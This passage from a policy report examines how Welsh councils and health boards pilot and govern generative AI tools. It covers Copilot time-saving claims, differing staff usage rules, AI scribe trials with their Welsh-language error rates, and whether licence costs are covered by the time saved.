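Two other departments in the same trial examined their own results. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) also surveyed a comparison group and estimated a smaller saving of 19 minutes a day. Evaluators at the Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot saved most users time but found no evidence that this improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Some tasks, such as scheduling and generating images, took longer with Copilot.

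Welsh civil servants may well have saved time too, but a council should not put 26 minutes a day into a business case as if it were a measured saving. It should certainly not count those minutes as money saved unless it knows what staff will do with them.

### Three sets of rules for staff

Staff also need rules on everyday questions, such as whether they may paste a resident's complaint into ChatGPT. The Welsh Government, Public Health Wales (the national public health agency) and Ceredigion council have different rules on such questions.

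The Welsh Government's *ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) is an internal security notice, released in November 2025 in response to a freedom of information request for the government's policy on AI in decision-making. But the notice deals mainly with data security and contains little about decisions. The other two documents are Public Health Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* (2026) and Ceredigion County Council's *Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025).

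| | Welsh Government | Public Health Wales | Ceredigion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Two versions of Copilot; ChatGPT and similar tools within limits | Organisation-controlled versions of Copilot, ChatGPT (in a pilot) and Gemini | No list; staff notify the information governance and ICT team before using any tool |
| Permitted data | Sensitive official information in Copilot; only public information in other tools | Only necessary data; staff should avoid personal, business or sensitive data | No personal or confidential data in public tools |
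| Checking | Manual review of all output | Human review of all output; no use in healthcare pathways without prior approval | Users review and edit output and are accountable for its accuracy |
| Disclosure | No rule | Required for external publications and where AI materially influenced the content | Required if AI produced most of the content |
| Approval to buy | From the Solution Design Authority, an internal body | From the budget holder and service desk for Copilot; a formal proposal for a new tool | No separate buying rule; a DPIA and a risk assessment come first |
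| Review | No date | After three years, in February 2029 | Every year |

The Welsh Government's rule on data is the easiest to follow, because a civil servant only needs to know which tool they are using. But the rule is dated, since the notice is from October 2024 and still refers to Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini that February. Ceredigion's policy still used the old name in October 2025.

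Public Health Wales has the clearest procedure for requesting a new tool, and it keeps a register of the tools it has approved or considered. Its data rules are harder to apply. It approved tools partly because they keep information confidential, yet it tells staff to avoid entering business data. Staff also need explicit authorisation to enter unpublished internal documents. Read strictly, this rule means an employee would need permission before asking Copilot to summarise an internal report.

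The guidance was already out of date when Public Health Wales published it in April 2026, because it described a ChatGPT pilot due to end in November 2025 as still running. A review in 2029 would be much too late.

Ceredigion's rules are the most demanding. Staff must notify the council before they use generative AI, even for help with one email, and every project needs a DPIA, however low the risk. Many people will be tempted to skip these steps, although breaking the policy can lead to disciplinary action. The council's disclosure rules are better. Staff can copy a short footnote stating that AI supported the work and that the author has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. Work that a person has fully reviewed and significantly changed needs no label.

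Only the Welsh Government's notice mentions involving unions. The omission is especially surprising in Ceredigion's policy, because unions would normally expect a say in rules that can lead to disciplinary action.

A public body writing its own rules could borrow the Welsh Government's simple link between tools and data, Public Health Wales' register and approval process, and Ceredigion's footnote and annual review. Suppliers add AI features to existing software every few months, so the body should also update its list of approved tools whenever a tool on it changes significantly, rather than wait for the annual review.

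## Running a pilot and deciding whether to extend it

A pilot lets a council try an AI tool with a few staff before paying for everyone to use it. A pilot is worth running only if a poor result could stop the purchase, so managers need to decide beforehand what would count as a poor result.

Suppose a council wants to try an AI scribe with some of its social workers. It needs:

- a baseline, such as a few weeks' record of how long staff spend writing up visits without the tool
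- a success measure that matters to residents, such as the number of days between a visit and a finished assessment, alongside a count of serious errors in the notes
- a comparison with similar staff who carry on without the tool, because write-up times can also fall when a team fills a vacancy or has a quiet month
- a test in Welsh, separate from the English one
- a decision rule, such as extending the tool only if it saves a set number of hours and serious errors do not increase

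Many councils measure little except time when they pilot AI. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers about AI transcription and found that evaluations were limited and put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). The 17 councils studied were all in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care, but Welsh pilots have much the same weakness.

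Health boards have firmer instructions than councils. The Welsh Government's NHS circular *The safe and responsible adoption of ambient voice technologies* (2025) told health boards to test a scribe's accuracy in Welsh before approving it. Clinicians must check every summary before it enters a patient's record, and patients must be able to refuse the recording or ask for it to stop. The circular also included the MHRA's advice that any scribe producing summaries is at least a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. Trials can have lighter controls because staff use the tool alongside their usual methods. The guidance was interim and due for review in April 2026.

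The best Welsh pilot design is in Hywel Dda University Health Board's *Proposal for the Introduction of Ambient AI into HDdUHB* (2026), which officials put to a committee that January. Between 20 and 40 clinicians in three or four services would use an AI scribe for 12 to 16 weeks, and the board would compare the results with usual care. It would test the tool in Welsh and English, study how clinicians spend their time, audit the notes and ask patients for feedback. The board would then spend six to eight weeks evaluating the pilot before any wider use.

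The plan has two weak points. Expansion depends on "verified benefits, safety, and affordability", but the officials set no figure for any of these. They also expected only 1,500 to 3,000 consultations in total, or five or six a week for each clinician. Many GPs see more patients than that in a morning, so the pilot would measure the time saved per consultation better than the effect on a full working day.

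In July, Hywel Dda University Health Board was still preparing to use AI more widely. Its *Review of Organisational Artificial Intelligence (AI) Readiness* (2026) proposed a year-long programme that would set baselines and success measures in months four to six, before the main projects began, which is the right order.

### The trial in Cwm Taf Morgannwg

The best-known Welsh trial took place in Cwm Taf Morgannwg health board's neurodevelopmental services, which assess children for autism and ADHD. CDPS supported the trial, in which clinicians used Magic Notes, a scribe made by Beam.

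The trial lasted six weeks. Government Transformation's *Wales pilots AI scribe in children's neurodiversity services* lists the time savings that CDPS reported:

| Task | Reported time saving |
|---|---|
| New patient assessment | 35–45% |
| Writing up a new patient assessment | 72–80% |
| Reviewing documents or summarising a patient's history | 67% |
| ADHD medication review | 50–65% |

Clinicians said they could give families more attention, and parents said the reports described their children well. *Empowering Neurodivergence Assessments*, the health board's own case study in KHub's online library of public-sector projects, puts the saving at up to half of a clinician's time "in some cases".

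Neither account gives the number of clinicians or explains how time was measured or whether the finished reports were checked for accuracy. This makes the percentages hard to use. A 75% saving is an hour and a half on a two-hour write-up but 15 minutes on a 20-minute one. If the figures are clinicians' own estimates, they could also be too high. Publishing the basic numbers is not difficult. Your Healthcare, an English provider of NHS services, tested the same product in similar teams and reported that 28 clinicians made 442 recordings in eight weeks.

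The wait matters most to families, and the health board has a good baseline for it. Its reply to a Freedom of Information request counted 2,896 children waiting for an assessment on 1 July 2025. A first appointment typically took 18 to 22 months. Families in Merthyr Tydfil and Rhondda Cynon Taf then waited another three to four months for a panel to discuss their child, and families in Bridgend waited another nine. A scribe will shorten the first wait only if clinicians use the time they save to see more children. It may do little about the second if the delay comes from how often the panel meets. Six weeks was too short to tell whether a scribe would shorten either wait.

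The Welsh test was the strongest part of the trial. The team tested Magic Notes with native Welsh speakers in a simulation suite at Swansea University and found an error rate of 11% in Welsh, compared with 6% in English. The team decided not to use the tool in Welsh-language sessions until its accuracy improves or they find a better one.

That was a sensible decision, but if scribes do speed up assessments, families who use Welsh may benefit less, and some may feel pressure to switch to English. The health board could check for this by comparing waiting times in the two languages.

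The Welsh Government was quick to build on the trial. On 27 March 2026, Jeremy Miles, then health secretary, announced that it would promote AI scribes for neurodevelopmental assessments "wherever appropriate". He cited successful pilots in Cwm Taf Morgannwg and Hywel Dda. He presumably meant an earlier pilot in Hywel Dda, since the trials that officials there proposed in January could not have finished by then. The published results from Cwm Taf Morgannwg justify a larger trial with a comparison group, but they are weak evidence for a national policy.

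### Pilots in social care

Carmarthenshire council tested two scribes at the same time. Social workers used Magic Notes, while several other departments tried Sgript, a cheaper general-purpose tool from the Cardiff company Stable. According to KHub's *Scribe Tools in Social Care and Wider Services*, Magic Notes saved each social worker a reported seven to ten hours a week, roughly a fifth to a quarter of a 37-hour week.

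The council judged Magic Notes' Welsh below standard and Sgript's acceptable. It nevertheless bought a 12-month subscription to Magic Notes, without deploying it in Welsh, and was still evaluating Sgript in March 2026. This fits poorly with the council's view that bilingual service is "non-negotiable" when it develops AI, though the short subscription keeps the cost of changing its mind low.

Running the pilots in parallel was a good idea, and the council learned a lot about price and Welsh. It was less useful for comparing time savings, because the two products went to different kinds of staff. The council also pays for pilots sensibly. A central budget covers the trial, and the service must then find the money if it wants to continue, which gives its managers a reason to examine the results closely.

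Neath Port Talbot's adult social workers also tried Magic Notes. KHub's *Supporting Adult Social Services* reports that they each saved about eight hours a week, that transcription was over 97% accurate and that all participants approved of the tool. Senior managers agreed to extend it to children's services. In September 2025, a committee of councillors noted an update on Magic Notes and Copilot, according to the Open Council Network's *Update on Implementation of Magic Notes and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

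An accuracy of 97% means an error rate of 3%, half the rate that Cwm Taf Morgannwg found for English with the same product. The software may have improved, or the two teams may have counted errors differently. A council should compare accuracy figures from different pilots only if it knows how each team produced them. Neath Port Talbot also gave little attention to Welsh because local demand is relatively low. Low demand might justify a smaller test, but the council's Welsh language duties still apply.

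| Pilot | Baseline | Comparison | Welsh test | Basis for extending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hywel Dda (planned) | Not specified | Usual care | Yes | Verified benefits, with no thresholds |
| Cwm Taf Morgannwg | Implied by the percentages but not reported | None reported | Yes, with error rates | None reported, except for Welsh |
| Carmarthenshire | None reported | Two products, in different services | Yes, but no scores reported | Staff feedback and the service's willingness to pay |
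| Neath Port Talbot | None reported | None reported | None reported | Senior managers' approval of the results |

Neath Port Talbot's next pilots, in areas such as education and food inspection, will each last 12 weeks and end with an evaluation report. This is an improvement, provided that a critical report can stop the rollout.

Figures from Powys give some reason to doubt that savings of seven to ten hours would continue in a wider rollout. KHub's *Enabling Narrative Analysis in Adult Social Care* reports that more than 700 staff there had used Magic Notes by March 2026, nine months after the council introduced it, and that the tool had processed over 28,000 records. That is about 40 records per person, or roughly one a week. Some staff will have started late or used the tool rarely, so others will have used it more often than that. Still, someone who makes one record a week is unlikely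 to save eight hours by it. Pilots tend to attract keen volunteers, and the colleagues who get the tool later may use it much less.

Powys has found a second use for its recordings. In a small project, people with experience of substance use told their stories, and AI picked out themes such as stigma and safety for staff to interpret. The council is exploring whether to analyse thousands of case files in the same way. People who agreed to let a social worker record a visit may not expect this, so the council should treat it as a new project with its own DPIA and pilot.

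More councils are adopting AI note-takers. Social services staff in the Vale of Glamorgan were using one by September 2026 (Gregory, 2026, *Vale Council turns to AI to give social workers more time*).

### Microsoft's figures for Copilot

Delaney (2026), *Less admin, more care*, is an article on Microsoft's website that features three Welsh councils. Microsoft, which sells the product, published all the figures in it, though council managers supplied at least some of them.

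In Rhondda Cynon Taf, about 350 staff use Copilot. They reportedly complete needs assessments almost four times as quickly as before and review case notes more than twice as quickly, and 86% say the quality of their work has improved. These figures come with no explanation of how they were measured. A needs assessment includes a conversation with the resident, which Copilot cannot shorten that much, so the fourfold figure probably refers only to the writing.

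Swansea has 1,000 Copilot licences, and 2,500 staff regularly use the simpler Copilot Chat. The council estimates that AI saved 5,400 staff hours in four weeks. Even if the licence holders accounted for all of that, they saved only about 80 minutes a week each on average. Users in the UK government's Copilot trial reported saving more, at 26 minutes a day.

Swansea has also begun to use AI in children's residential care to look for early signs of risk in daily records. The council needs to judge the system by how many real risks it misses and how often it raises a false alarm, rather than by hours saved. It also needs to compare both figures with what experienced staff notice by themselves.

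Carmarthenshire built a chatbot that finds answers for call centre staff while residents wait on the phone. Copilot also reportedly helped bring complaint responses well within the council's ten-day target. Response time is a better measure than staff opinion, because the council can take it directly from its records.

### Do the savings cover the licences?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether staff estimate their savings correctly. Take a team of 20 social workers who each report saving eight hours a week, as in Neath Port Talbot. The other inputs are assumptions:

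- Each person spends two hours a week checking drafts (eight drafts at 15 minutes each), and the reported saving does not already allow for this.
- An hour of a social worker's time costs the council £30, including pension and national insurance.
- Licences cost about £123 per person per week. This is the midpoint of Hywel Dda's estimate for its pilots, which was £60,000 to £100,000 for about 30 users over four to six months.

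The last column shows what happens if the true saving is only half of what staff report.

| Each week, for the team of 20 | Reports are accurate | True saving is half |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 160 hours | 80 hours |
| Time spent checking drafts | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Net saving | 120 hours | 40 hours |
| Value of the net saving | £3,600 | £1,200 |
| Cost of licences | £2,460 | £2,460 |
| Result | £1,140 gain | £1,260 loss |

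Halving the reported saving cuts the net saving by two-thirds, because the drafts take just as long to check. The council should extend the tool if the reported saving is accurate but, on cost alone, should not if the true saving is half that. If staff had already allowed for checking in their estimates, the halved saving would be worth £2,400 and the team would roughly break even.

Whether the licences pay for themselves also depends on their price. Hywel Dda's range works out at between £1,540 and £3,850 a week for 20 people. The halved saving does not cover the licences even at the lowest of these prices, and the full saving does not cover them at the highest. If the true saving is half the full figure, the licences pay for themselves only below £60 per person per week. A council on an annual contract may pay much less than a health board running a short pilot.

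Under the assumptions in the table, the team breaks even when the tool saves each person about six hours a week, before deducting time spent checking. A council could use that threshold to decide whether to extend the pilot. It should then time a sample of write-ups with and without the tool, because the uncertainty comes from asking people to estimate their own savings.

The net 120 hours equal the work of about three full-time social workers, but they reduce the council's spending only if it hires fewer agency staff or leaves posts vacant. A council might reasonably accept a small loss if the tool makes social workers less likely to quit, but it would then need to track how many leave.

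### From pilots to larger contracts

Some councils have moved on to much larger commitments. In November 2026 the supplier ICS.AI announced that Pembrokeshire council had appointed it to run a £4.95 million AI programme. *Pembrokeshire Council appoints ICS.AI for AI Transformation* (2026) describes this as the most comprehensive AI adoption programme in Welsh local government. That is the company's sales claim, and it is not evidence that the programme will save money.

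Pembrokeshire County Council's *Annual Self-Assessment 2024-25* acknowledged that nobody had been coordinating transformation work across the whole authority. In April 2025 the council's cabinet set up a Transformation and Innovation Board, with digital services and AI among its themes. According to a January 2026 cabinet report quoted by Tenby Today, the transformation programme had "lacked some focus" in recent years. The cabinet member for residents' services chairs the board, the director of resources is the senior responsible officer, and the cabinet was to receive updates twice a year.

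In September 2026 Pembrokeshire council again froze non-essential spending because it expected to overspend by more than £2 million that year, as Sinclair (2026) reported in *£2.2m projected overspend prompts council spending freeze*. A council in that position can still justify a large AI contract as an investment that will reduce later costs, but that argument holds only if the savings arrive. Pembrokeshire has also had trouble learning from its projects before. After a review in 2023, Audit Wales called on it to develop ways to identify and share lessons from digital work (*Digital Strategy Review*).

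All these documents predate the announcement. They show who is responsible for the programme but not what savings the council expects. Pembrokeshire should publish its baseline and the savings it expects each year, so that councillors can use the twice-yearly updates to check whether the programme is working.

Monmouthshire has been more open about its costs. In June 2026 its cabinet approved a three-year AI programme with SRS, an IT service it shares with other public bodies. The decision record, Monmouthshire County Council's *Building the Foundations for a Data and AI Enabled Council*, puts the council's contribution to the programme and the first phase of a data modernisation project at £596,654, to be paid from reserves. More than three-quarters of that falls in the first year, so the council would save little by stopping at the end of that year if the results were disappointing. Some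 early spending is unavoidable, though, when a council has to put its data in order.

The NHS has considered a far longer commitment. In August 2025 Digital Health and Care Wales asked suppliers about AI scribes for GP practices. Its preliminary notice, *DHCW Market Engagement RFI* (2025), gave an estimated contract term of ten years from August 2026, which is a very long time for software that changes so fast. A public body that wants a long contract to get a better price should insist on the right to leave early, without penalty, if the tool misses agreed targets for time saved, accuracy and performance in Welsh.
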